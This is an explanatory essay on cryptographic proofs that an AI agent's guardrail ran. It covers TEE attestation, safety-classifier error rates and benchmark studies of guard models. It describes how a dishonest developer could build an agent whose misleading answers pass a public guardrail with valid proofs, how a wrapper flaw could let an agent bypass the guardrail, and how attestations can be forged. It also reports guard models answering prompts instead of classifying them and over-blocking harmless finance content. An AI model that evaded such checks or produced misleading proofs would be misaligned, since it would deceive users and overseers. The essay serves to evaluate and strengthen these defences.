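# Why a verified AI guardrail is not a verified-safe AI system

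## Guardrails, safety classifiers and proofs that code ran

An AI guardrail is a check outside the main AI model that allows, blocks or changes the model's inputs, outputs or actions. Developers put guardrails around chatbots and around AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan steps, call other software and act on someone's behalf. An agent that people reach over the internet runs on machines its developer controls, so users normally have only the developer's word that it has a guardrail. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a developer use cryptographic evidence to prove, for a single answer, that a named and published guardrail ran before the answer went out.

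Consider a finance agent that comments on market news in a chat. Its developer announces that a fact-checking guardrail screens every answer, and a user who is about to act on one asks for the proof. The user verifies that the published fact-checker did run on this answer, but the advice is still false. Jin and colleagues themselves give the example of a financial news agent that misleads people while showing a valid proof, and they warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety. The cryptography works in this case, but the user has mistaken proof that the guardrail ran for proof that the answer is true.

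### Where a guardrail sits and how it decides

An input guardrail checks the user's message before it reaches the model. An output guardrail checks the model's answer before it reaches the user, and a tool-call guardrail checks an agent's request to another program, such as an order to sell shares, before that program carries it out. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework for agents, the output check comes last, so it can still stop a bad answer after an attack has influenced the agent. It compares each answer with one list of what the agent may say and do and another of what it must not, such as disclosing confidential information.

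A guardrail is also limited by its position, because a control can evaluate only what passes through the point where it is placed. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) starts from this observation and measures which of an agent's actions various controls actually check. If the finance agent can also place trades, a fact-checker on its chat answers won't check those trades.

Some guardrails follow written rules. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* compares a traditional rules engine for payment fraud to a checklist that flags transactions based on preset criteria. A rule for the finance agent might block every answer that contains the words "guaranteed return". Anyone can read that rule and predict what it will do, including that it will miss the same promise worded differently.

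A safety classifier is a trained model that labels content safe or unsafe. Training adjusts its millions or billions of numerical weights until its labels mostly match a set of labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rule it follows. A common example is Llama Guard, a family of small language models that sort messages by type of hazard. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (inputs that get harmful content past a safeguard), reports that trained guardrails capture more complex patterns than rules do and handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better. But nobody can tell from the weights what a classifier will let through, so it has to be tested.

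Loki, the open-source fact-checker that Jin and colleagues used in the running case, extracts the factual claims from an answer and searches the web for evidence. Like a classifier, it then outputs a label that can be wrong.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

Many classifiers produce a score, such as a number *s* between 0 and 1, with higher values indicating stronger suspicion that an item is unsafe. The guardrail then blocks the item if *s* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the decision threshold. For example, the finance agent might give 1,000 answers, of which 100 are misleading and 900 are sound. The counts below are invented to show the arithmetic.

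| Threshold *t* | Misleading, blocked | Misleading, let through | Sound, blocked | Sound, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail lets through 20 of the 100 misleading answers, so its miss rate (also called the false negative rate) is 20%. Its recall, the share of misleading answers it catches, is 80%. It also blocks 45 of the 900 sound answers, so its false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is 5%. Of the 125 answers it blocks, 80 are misleading, so its precision is 64%.

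Raising the threshold *t* from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts false alarms to 1% and raises precision to 87%, but it doubles the miss rate to 40%. At 0.3, the guardrail misses only 5% of the misleading answers but blocks 20% of the sound ones. Every item that scores above 0.8 also scores above 0.5, so raising the threshold never adds to the set of blocked items. Misses therefore rise or stay level, and false alarms fall or stay level. To reduce both at once, a developer needs a classifier that better separates misleading answers from sound ones.

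Choosing *t* therefore means judging which error does more harm, and the two errors affect different people. Blocking a sound answer annoys a customer, who complains to the developer. A misleading answer that gets through costs the user money, perhaps months later. A proof that the guardrail ran is available at any of the three thresholds, so at 0.8, 40 misleading answers could each come with a valid proof.

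### What it takes to prove that code ran

Four technologies make up such a proof. The simplest is the hash, a short string that a hash function computes from a file. NIST, the US standards agency, likens it to a fingerprint in its glossary entry *hash function*. The string has the same length whatever the size of the file, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, or construct a file to match a hash chosen beforehand. According to IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function*, changing one bit of the input gives a radically different result. So a user who has the hash of a program can check whether a copy of that program is exact without comparing the two line by line.

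A digital signature ties a piece of data to whoever signed it. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a valid signature shows where the data came from and that nobody has altered them since, but it does not hide them. It also does not show whether the data are true. A certificate, itself a signed statement, links the public key to a company or person.

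A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that can sign a statement of which code it ran. NIST describes it as an area that the processor protects, so that even privileged software on the same machine cannot see what happens inside. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* says the protection is meant to hold even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. This matters for the finance agent because the user wants protection from the developer, among others, and the developer administers the machine.

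The signed statement is the attestation. Suppose a published program *f* runs in a TEE, takes an input *x* and returns an answer *r*. When *f* loads, the TEE computes its hash, which engineers call the measurement. After the run, *f* hands over a hash of *x* and *r*, and the TEE signs both hashes together. The user then makes three checks:

1. The signature is valid under the public key of the TEE's maker or of the cloud company that runs it.
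2. The measurement equals the hash that the user computes from the published code of *f*.
3. The other hash equals the hash of the question the user asked and the answer the user received.

Skipping a check is risky because a statement can have a genuine signature but no useful content. Amazon Web Services' *Cryptographic attestation* states that an enclave (its word for the isolated area) started in debug mode issues attestation documents whose measurements are all zeros, and that these documents are useless as evidence.

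Even after all three checks, the user still has to trust somebody. The signature is only as trustworthy as the company behind the key, and anyone with physical access to the device can attempt attacks that a remote party cannot. In *RFC 9334*, a reference architecture for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues make that point about physical access and distinguish trust from trustworthiness. "Trust is a choice one makes about another system", while trustworthiness is a quality of that system. An attestation gives the user a fact on which to base the choice, but somebody still has to decide that the program with this hash deserves trust.

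The word "attestation" can be confusing here because people in AI governance use it more broadly. RAND applies it to technical assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A user with that meaning in mind will read "attested guardrail" as a claim about quality. In the narrow sense that matters for the finance agent, an attestation only identifies the code, so a fact-checker that approved every answer would still have a valid hash.

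### Two claims and what lies between them

The user of the finance agent has evidence for this claim:

*Guardrail g ran on input x and returned r.*

What the user wants to know is something else:

*r is safe.*

Evidence for the claim about *g* is proof of execution. Proof of safety would be evidence that the output, or the system, does not cause a defined harm. Inferring safety from execution requires further premises, none of which the attestation supplies.

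One premise is that the guardrail labels answers correctly. Both guardrails that Jin and colleagues ran made errors on ordinary test data. As the invented figures in the table show, such errors let through some fixed share of the bad answers, each with a correct record that the guardrail checked it.

Ordinary test data also do not measure how well a guardrail resists attack. A miss rate is an average over a collected sample, but an attacker looks for the cases the classifier gets wrong, and one such case may be enough. A guardrail with a miss rate of 1% in testing could therefore have a far higher one against an attacker, and the test result does not show how much higher.

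Guardrails also differ in what they count as unsafe. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) points out that content guards such as Llama Guard sort text against fixed lists of harms and treat safety as a property of the text in isolation. A fact-checker uses a narrower definition, under which only false factual claims are harmful. The advice "Put your savings into this share" contains no claim that a web search could refute, and the sentences around it may all be true but can still mislead because of what they leave out. The guardrail could therefore work as its makers intended and the user could still be badly advised.

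Finally, harm happens in the world, after the check. *AgentTrust* (2026), which evaluates agents' actions before they take effect, gives the example of a command that erases a whole disk. Llama Guard's verdict on the command depends on the words around it, although what matters is that the erasure can't be undone. The harm from financial advice also depends on more than the words. A sentence about a share that is harmless to a curious reader can ruin one who has borrowed money to follow it, and the guardrail checks the sentence without any information about the reader's circumstances.

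### Two adversaries, and the missing key

How well a guardrail holds up under attack depends on who is attacking. Most people imagine an honest service and a user who attacks it to extract something harmful that the developer wants to withhold. The developer then has some advantages, because it can watch the traffic, change the guardrail without notice and close accounts, while the user sees only the service's responses.

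Jin and colleagues designed their system to catch AI agent developers who skip the advertised guardrail or secretly run an altered copy. Attestation works well against this because altered code has a different hash. It does less against a developer who runs the guardrail faithfully but builds an agent whose misleading or harmful answers pass it, so that users receive those answers with a valid proof. This developer has the guardrail's code and can privately test answers against it. The developer also writes the agent's instructions, which the system deliberately keeps private. Monitoring and account bans don't help, because the developer is the one who would do the monitoring.

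Either adversary may be an adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in place and adjusts to it. Cryptographers have long assumed such an opponent. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except its key is public. This is because designs leak and are slow and expensive to replace, whereas a key is short and its owner can change it in moments.

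Researchers have applied the principle to machine learning. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, tells evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence may keep a secret, but the secret should be easy to replace, and attackers should not be able to extract it by querying the system. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) reaches a compatible view from the older engineering principle of open design. It argues that hiding a model makes attacks harder, but an adaptive attacker can still get round the defence.

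A classifier's weights would make a poor secret key, because replacing them requires retraining and every verdict reveals a little about where the classifier's boundary runs. The threshold is easy to change, but an answer that scores near zero passes at any threshold a developer would accept. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed adding a real key, in the form of a secret block inside the classifier. The attacker may know the architecture and the training data and may observe the outputs, but has no direct access to that block. This helps against a dishonest developer only if someone else keeps the key. A TEE might do so in principle, though the developer could still submit answers and see which ones pass.

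The finance agent's guardrail is public, and no part of it works as a key. The TEE platform does have a key, which it uses to sign the statement that the guardrail ran. Forging that signature is infeasible as far as anyone knows, but there is no comparable guarantee that it is hard to find a false answer the fact-checker will accept. The developer can't simply hide the code to make that search harder, because users need the published code to work out which measurement to expect. If the code were secret, users could confirm that some program ran but couldn't find out what it checks.

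## An engineering experiment that proves a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues posted their paper in March 2026 and presented it at a workshop of that year's ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Their project page gives a fictional example of the false advertising they want to prevent. A company's investment assistant carries a "fact-checked" label, but the developer has switched the fact-checker off, and hidden instructions tell the assistant to promote the company's own shares.

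Publishing the whole agent would let others verify that the guardrail ran, but developers treat their instructions to an agent as a trade secret, so the system keeps those instructions private. It does not try to hide the conversation from the developer, who usually relays the messages anyway.

### The protocol, step by step

Everything depends on a wrapper program *f*, which contains the guardrail *g* and its settings and carries all the agent's traffic. The developer publishes *f*. The protocol then runs as follows:

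1. The developer starts *f* in a TEE, which records the measurement *m*.
2. The developer then loads the private agent *A* into the running program as a secret input. *A* is not part of *m*, so the developer can rewrite the agent's instructions without changing the measurement.
3. A user sends a question *x*. The wrapper runs the agent on it, applies the guardrail to the input, the tool calls and the output, and produces the answer *r* = *g*(*x*, *A*).
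4. The wrapper computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and the TEE signs *m* and *d* together.
5. The user receives *r* with the signed document and makes the usual three checks, on the signature, *m* and *d*.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run software tools and chat on messaging platforms. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the language model and AWS Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. Here *f* is a complete system image with a small Linux kernel, supporting libraries and a start-up script. The script isolates the network, registers the guardrail, and starts the agent and a local relay server. The relay is the agent's only route to a language model, so every input, tool call and output goes through the guardrail there. The relay holds each answer until it is complete, so users don't see the words appear one by one as in most chatbots.

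In the demonstration, a Telegram user with $20,000 in savings asks whether to put all of it into a newly launched crypto token and requests proof with the answer. The agent advises against it and adds a short note that the TEE has verified the reply. That note is ordinary generated text, which any bot could imitate. The evidence is in the full signed document. The user requests it with a special command, and the relay attaches it without involving the language model.

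### Tamper tests, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of cheating. They changed a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a random byte of the attestation document (100 trials) and the answer shown to the user (100 trials). Verification failed in all 210 trials, as it should have. The altered code produced a different measurement, the altered document had an invalid signature, and the altered answer no longer matched its hash.

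These results are good evidence that the software works as designed. They are weaker evidence that it would withstand a resourceful developer, because each test changed something the signature covers, and the known properties of hashes and signatures already imply that such changes will be detectable. Attacks that leave all the signed data intact are harder to detect.

The second set of measurements concerned speed. The test inputs for Llama Guard 3, the safety guardrail, came from ToxicChat, a dataset of real messages to a chatbot. The inputs for Loki, the fact-checker, came from FacTool-KBQA, a set of factual questions.

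| Task | In the TEE | Ordinary server | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Answering ToxicChat messages | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki fact-check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Answering FacTool questions | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

The extra time comes from encryption and from network relays inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues give an average of 34%, which is the mean of the two ToxicChat rows; the mean of all four rows is 30%. Creating the signed document adds about 98 milliseconds, and checking it takes about 5 milliseconds.

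For the finance agent, an answer with a proof would arrive about five seconds later than one without. Most of the wait is for the fact-check, which takes 16 seconds even on an ordinary server and varies between answers by far more than the proof adds. People who already accept that wait will probably accept the proof as well.

Cost is a bigger obstacle for small developers. The experiment's server costs $0.192 an hour, while a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw costs $0.0104, so the experiment's server is 18.5 times as expensive. Over a month of continuous use, that is about $140 instead of less than $8. The server costs more mainly because a Nitro enclave has to hold the kernel, the libraries and the guardrail's whole runtime in memory at once, which requires a larger machine. The extra cost would be much lower for a business that already rents a machine of that size.

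### The model behind the guardrail

Llama Guard itself did not run in the enclave. The wrapper sent each text to OpenRouter, a commercial service that forwards requests to companies hosting language models, and acted on the label it returned. GPT-5.1 also ran elsewhere, and Loki relies on outside services for its web searches. So the attestation proves that the published program sent the text to OpenRouter's address and applied the reply, but not which model produced that reply.

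*NanoZK* (2026), which describes a method for proving the outputs of language models, notes that a provider might silently substitute a cheaper model, compress the model heavily or return stored outputs. At present, only contracts deter this. The wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine provider, but that provider may still do any of these things. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust these services.

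This gap is of limited use to a dishonest developer, because the address is part of the published code and changing it would change *m*. An unnoticed loss of quality is the more likely problem. A guard model's test accuracy applies only to the weights that were tested, and the user can't tell whether those weights judged the answer.

Closing the gap means running the guard model in a TEE too. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) did this for general language models, using an Intel TEE connected to an Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU) with confidential-computing features. The system hashes the model's weights, the question and the answer, and the TEE signs the hashes. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, the same size as the guard model in Jin and colleagues' experiment, a single answer took 43 seconds with the proof and 15 without it. Hashing 15 gigabytes of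 weights took nearly all the extra time. In a session of 50 questions, the system hashed the weights only once, and the proof raised the total time from 227 seconds to 256. A guard model that stays loaded all day would spread the hashing time over thousands of checks, so the price of confidential GPUs is probably a bigger barrier than the delay.

### The program around the guardrail

An attestation identifies the wrapper but cannot show that it is free of flaws. Such flaws are especially worrying because the agent runs in the same enclave and the TEE does not measure it. Jin and colleagues warn that a flaw in the wrapper might let the agent run its own commands there and bypass the guardrail. The measurement would stay the same, so users would receive valid proofs for answers that no guardrail had checked.

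Isolation inside the enclave offers little help. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a guide for developers from the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends treating an enclave as a single trust zone, so that the compromise of one component counts as the compromise of all of them. The image in this experiment contains a lot of code to keep free of such flaws: an operating-system kernel, two programming-language environments and an agent framework whose purpose is to run tools.

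Jin and colleagues' remedy is to let the developer add only prompts and similar text that the computer cannot execute after the measurement. The developer could still write misleading instructions but could no longer add a private program. Any custom software the agent needs would have to be in the published wrapper, where users could inspect it and the TEE would measure it. This seems a sensible trade, though some developers will not want to publish their tools.

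The user also has to know which measurement to expect. They can compute it from the developer's released image, but this proves only that the running copy matches the released one. To connect the image to readable source code, somebody has to rebuild it from that source and get the same hash. In an earlier post in the same series, Trail of Bits found that enclave images include ready-made AWS files for the kernel, the start-up program and a driver. AWS says which source code produced them, but Trail of Bits had no way to verify this.

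The demonstration instructions tell users to compare the hash of the application code. A careful user would also compare the hash of the entire image, kernel included, from the same signed document.

### The companies behind the signature

Even a perfect wrapper depends on the maker of the TEE. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE technology, users trust that AMD's chips contain no back door, that AMD keeps its root keys secure, that its security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws and that its certificates are authentic. Nitro users trust AWS in the same way. Jin and colleagues accept this because the developer already depends on the cloud company, so the proof adds no new organisation to trust.

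Published guidance has been misleading about how much physical protection a TEE provides. RAND's guide repeats a claim from Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer's survey of the field, recounts that in autumn 2025, researchers with physical access to servers and about $1,000 of equipment extracted signing keys in under 45 minutes and forged attestations that passed Intel's standard verification. SecurityWeek reported that the later of two such attacks affected current Intel and AMD products and the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. A guard model on a confidential GPU would therefore depend on hardware with the same weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for mitigating such attacks, attributes them to the memory encryption built into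 the processors, which only a hardware change can fix.

The manufacturers did not dispute the findings. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigations. In December 2025, however, AMD released updates against a different attack requiring physical access, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places that attack outside the threat model. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the autumn attack in the wild.

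Physical attacks are difficult in a guarded data centre. But *Mind the Gap*, by the blockchain company Flashbots, explains that an attestation identifies the processor and the code, not where the machine is. An attestation from a garage looks the same as one from a commercial data centre. This matters because the developer has the strongest motive to forge a proof of guardrail and may own the machine.

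A data-centre operator can help by signing a statement that a particular machine belongs to its fleet. Intel has published a scheme for this called Platform Ownership Endorsement, but the engineer's survey found that its tools had not yet shipped. The endorsement also depends on the operator keeping good records. Flashbots notes that a stolen machine would keep its endorsement until that expired or the operator revoked it.

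Some attacks need no physical access. In 2026, researchers described a flaw in AMD's technology that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports, and Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware fixes for its server processors. Users who check the firmware version included in an attestation can reject machines that lack the fixes.

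None of these attacks targeted Nitro, the platform in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Only AWS can issue a Nitro attestation, so a dishonest developer cannot produce one on a machine at home. The drawback is that users depend entirely on AWS. According to the engineer's survey, Nitro has no memory encryption and does not protect against an AWS insider with physical access. AWS states that its operators have no way to access customers' instances, and in a conference presentation AWS (2026) describes a security chip that protects against physical attacks. A user of the finance agent has to take these statements largely on trust. That seems reasonable for ordinary financial advice, since AWS would be putting a very large business at risk if it helped one small developer deceive customers. It would be less reasonable where a government had both the power and a reason to compel AWS to cooperate.

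### Proofs for some answers and not others

A developer can choose which proofs people see without tampering with the guardrail, the wrapper or the hardware. The general design creates a fresh attestation for every question, but in the Telegram demonstration, users get one only when they ask for it or when the agent decides a question is serious enough. A developer could publish 50 attested answers that turned out well and leave out hundreds that turned out badly. All 50 proofs would be genuine, but readers would overestimate how good the advice usually is.

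The demonstration also omits the question from the signed data, using Hash(*r*) instead of Hash(*x*, *r*). Someone who later sees the answer "Yes, sell now" with a valid proof can't confirm which share the user asked about. This omission matters most when proofs are shared outside the original conversation, since the person who asked already knows the question.

Even that person has to compare texts carefully, because the agent writes its intended answer in a request for attestation and then writes the chat message separately. In the example that Jin and colleagues print, the two begin with slightly different words. That difference is harmless, but the guarantee applies to the text in the signed document, and a user who reads only the chat message may be relying on different wording.

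Several of these weaknesses have known remedies. The system can sign the question along with the answer, as the general design already specifies. It can also include a nonce, a fresh random value that the user chooses, so that nobody can present an old attestation as new. Trail of Bits advises users to check both the nonce and the timestamp. For longer conversations, Chantasantitam and colleagues have the TEE sign a hash of the whole chat history, so a developer cannot drop an exchange without changing the hash.

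Those measures protect someone taking part in the conversation. An outsider who sees only a selection of the answers would need a complete public record, with the answers numbered in order so that gaps are visible. A Nitro enclave loses its data when it shuts down, so the count would have to be kept elsewhere. A simpler policy is to attach a proof to every answer automatically and tell users to treat a missing proof as a warning. Each proof takes about a tenth of a second, so the delay is not a major problem.

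### Why the guardrail is public, and the alternatives

Users need the published wrapper for the expected measurement and to know what *d* means. They can see from the code that the program hashes the actual question and the answer that came out of the guardrail. If the program were secret, it could produce a valid signature over any text, including an answer that no guardrail had checked.

This openness also lets a dishonest developer study the guardrail. Other methods keep more of the system private, though they prove somewhat different things.

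*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove a model's test result. The model provider loads the encrypted model into a trusted execution environment (TEE), and an auditor loads an encrypted test program and test questions. Neither sees what the other loaded. The TEE runs the test, signs the score together with hashes of the model and the audit, and publishes the result in a transparency log. Later users receive evidence that an answer came from the model with that score.

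Secret test questions have an advantage over a public guardrail because they make it harder for a provider to prepare the model for the test. But the score describes average performance on the test, and nothing checks individual answers. The finance agent could run on a model with an excellent score and still mislead people because of its private instructions, which the audit never covered. Jin and colleagues see another practical advantage in their approach, which lets a developer adopt an existing guardrail without repeating a full audit.

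The prototype also shows how expensive audits inside a TEE can be. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. They list prices per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) of $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on comparable processors without it and $0.12 on a GPU. The TEE cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processing and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the ratio between ordinary processors and the GPU. They expect a GPU with confidential-computing features to reduce the total overhead to as little as fivefold.

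They also suggest running an audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that users can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a result harder to fake, but it weakens secrecy because any one broken TEE could leak the model or the test questions.

Attested property cards are more flexible. Developers often publish a "model card", a short document about a model's training, intended use and test results, but readers normally have to trust its contents. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses a TEE to sign this information and adds an "inference card", which ties one output to a particular model and input. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system extends the idea to large language models. A user of the finance agent could learn from a card exactly which model produced an answer, while the weights stay secret. The card could also identify the guard model, which would complement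 Jin and colleagues' proof. A card that identifies only the agent's model provides no evidence that anything screened its output.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the dependence on trusted hardware. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists their main requirements: an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true. The company hosting Llama Guard could in principle prove that a particular set of weights had produced a label, so the user would not need to trust that company or any chip maker for this step.

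These proofs require a lot of computation. Duddu and colleagues cite 72 seconds for one pass through the training data of a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes to verify a single training step of VGG11, an image classifier far smaller than today's language models. These figures overstate the problem for guardrails, because producing an answer takes much less work than training. But even for verifying a model's outputs, Schnabl and colleagues describe one such method as orders of magnitude slower than their own. NanoZK proves a language model's computation layer by layer to reduce the difficulty, but some standard operations still do not fit easily into the arithmetic that the proofs use. A TEE is therefore the more practical choice for a chat agent in 2026.

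If the guardrail is secret, even a zero-knowledge proof would show the user only that some fixed set of weights approved the answer, not whether those weights were any good at detecting false advice. An outside auditor could examine the guardrail and sign a statement that the program with a certain hash was a competent fact-checker. The user would then compare the attested measurement with the hash in that statement.

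The parts for such an arrangement already exist. Duddu and colleagues combine TEE signatures with certificates from trusted outside organisations, and Chantasantitam and colleagues let a trusted authority supply the hashes that users should expect. A separate company that owned the guardrail could load it into the TEE in encrypted form, much as auditors load their test questions in Schnabl and colleagues' design. The finance agent's developer could not then read the code, but could still submit answers and see the verdicts.

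| Approach | What the proof establishes | What can stay private | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of guardrail | A published guardrail ran on this answer | The agent | The TEE provider and any outside model services |
| Attestable audit | The answer came from a model with a certain test score | The model and the test questions | The TEE provider and the auditor |
| Attested property card | The answer came from a certain model and input | The model's weights | The TEE provider and whoever supplies the expected hashes |
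| Zero-knowledge proof | A certain computation produced this result | The model's weights | Whoever vouches for the model |
| Auditor's endorsement of a hash | An approved private guardrail ran on this answer | The agent and the guardrail | The TEE provider and the auditor |

Jin and colleagues reject relying on an auditor because their agents operate across many platforms, where no single auditor has everyone's trust. But their recommendation still depends on outside judgment. They advise users to demand proofs only for "best-practice" open-source guardrails and wrappers, which the community would identify through research, shared benchmarks and adversarial testing. They expect most casual users to rely on that judgment without examining the code.

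Community endorsement is better than letting each developer choose any guardrail and advertise the resulting proof, and it spreads the judgment over many people. It also creates continuing work. Every change to the guardrail or the wrapper gives a new measurement, so an endorsement of one version does not carry over to the next, and somebody has to withdraw the endorsement when testers find a serious weakness. No organization was doing this for agent guardrails when the paper appeared, and Jin and colleagues describe the process as still to be established. The community would first have to decide how many errors a best-practice guardrail may make.

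## Benchmark studies of how often safety classifiers err

Jin and colleagues expect shared benchmarks to help the community choose best-practice guardrails. A benchmark for a safety classifier is a fixed set of items that people or other AI models have labelled safe or unsafe. Researchers run the classifier on every item and count how often its verdict differs from the label. Several groups have tested Llama Guard 3 8B, the guard model in Jin and colleagues' experiment, and measured miss rates from 15% to 78%.

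Many papers publish neither error rate and give only the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same F1 score can come with very different miss rates. In the invented example of the finance agent, F1 is 71% at thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.8, but the miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%.

### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets: 800 harmful requests and jailbreaks, and 500 ordinary messages to a chatbot. Young wrote the other 145 for the study and labelled 135 of them harmful. (The paper's list of sources adds up to 1,545, apparently because it includes 100 benign prompts that the results leave out.)

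| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts passed | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% | 94.3% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 44.8% | 89.8% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
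| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Llama Guard 7B (community version) | 4.5% | 99.4% | – | – |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Accuracy fell least, by 6.5 points, for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, but it started lower because the model caught only about half of the harmful prompts and failed to mark a third of the benign ones as safe. In 11% of its responses, Granite Guardian answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron did the same in 13.6% of its responses, and some of those answers were harmful.

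Two Llama Guard models passed 97% and 99% of the benign prompts but caught only 21.8% and 4.5% of the harmful ones. A user would learn almost nothing about the checked content from a valid proof that the community version had run.

Accuracy exaggerates the fall for some of these models, because 93% of the new prompts are harmful, compared with 62% of the public ones. A guard that passes nearly everything gets the benign prompts right, so its accuracy drops when they make up a smaller share of the test, even if it treats harmful prompts as before. Young's percentages are precise enough to recover the counts behind them, except for how each model handled the ten benign new prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B has an accuracy gap of 26 points, but the share of harmful prompts it caught did not clearly decline, at 21 to 22% of the public ones and 19 to 27% of the new ones. Qwen3Guard did get much worse,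 catching about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29 to 36% of the harmful new ones. WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 fell from more than 80% to about 50% or less.

This result is serious for the three best models, but it comes from 145 prompts written by a single author. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for these models and acknowledges that the prompts may favour styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

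Some of the labels are also debatable, although Young reports that annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). The prompts that a guard was supposed to block include a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix and a customer's request for a refund after the deadline. There is little reason for a general safety classifier to block the refund request, because a late refund breaks only the shop's own rules.

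Young suspects that some guard models had seen the public prompts during training, but says the study cannot prove this contamination. The new prompts also differ in style from most of the public ones, which could produce the same gap. The ten models' combined error rate was above 50% on both of the large public jailbreak collections, which is higher than expected if contamination had helped all of them.

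### Checking answers and reasoning

Young tested only prompts, but the finance agent's guardrail has to judge answers. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, final answers and reasoning traces, the text that many current models write while working towards an answer. A model can set out dangerous details in its trace and still give a safe answer by refusing the request.

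Wu and colleagues took 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. Four models wrote traces and answers. Two had their normal safety training, and the other two were altered copies that rarely refuse. This produced 5,000 complete cases, in which 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers were unsafe. They tested 18 guard models, which averaged an F1 of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on traces. Fourteen of the 18 did best on prompts and worst on traces. A guardrail's score on prompts therefore probably overstates how well it checks answers.

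The paper gives exact miss and false alarm rates for only two models, PolyGuard 8B and YuFeng-XGuard 8B, which it highlights for balancing the two errors well. PolyGuard missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and blocked 9.1% of safe ones. YuFeng-XGuard missed 10.6% of unsafe answers, with a false alarm rate of 14.8%, and 13.7% of unsafe traces, with a false alarm rate of 15.8%.

Llama Guard 3 8B had a published F1 of 66.0% on answers. Wu and colleagues report that its precision was well above its recall, and F1 always lies between the two, so its recall was below 66%. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so recall was at least F1/(2 − F1), or 49%. The model therefore let through between 34% and 51% of the unsafe answers.

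In one false alarm close to the running case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless exchange about investment products because it misclassified a general overview as unqualified financial advice. That guard would sometimes block a finance agent's ordinary answers.

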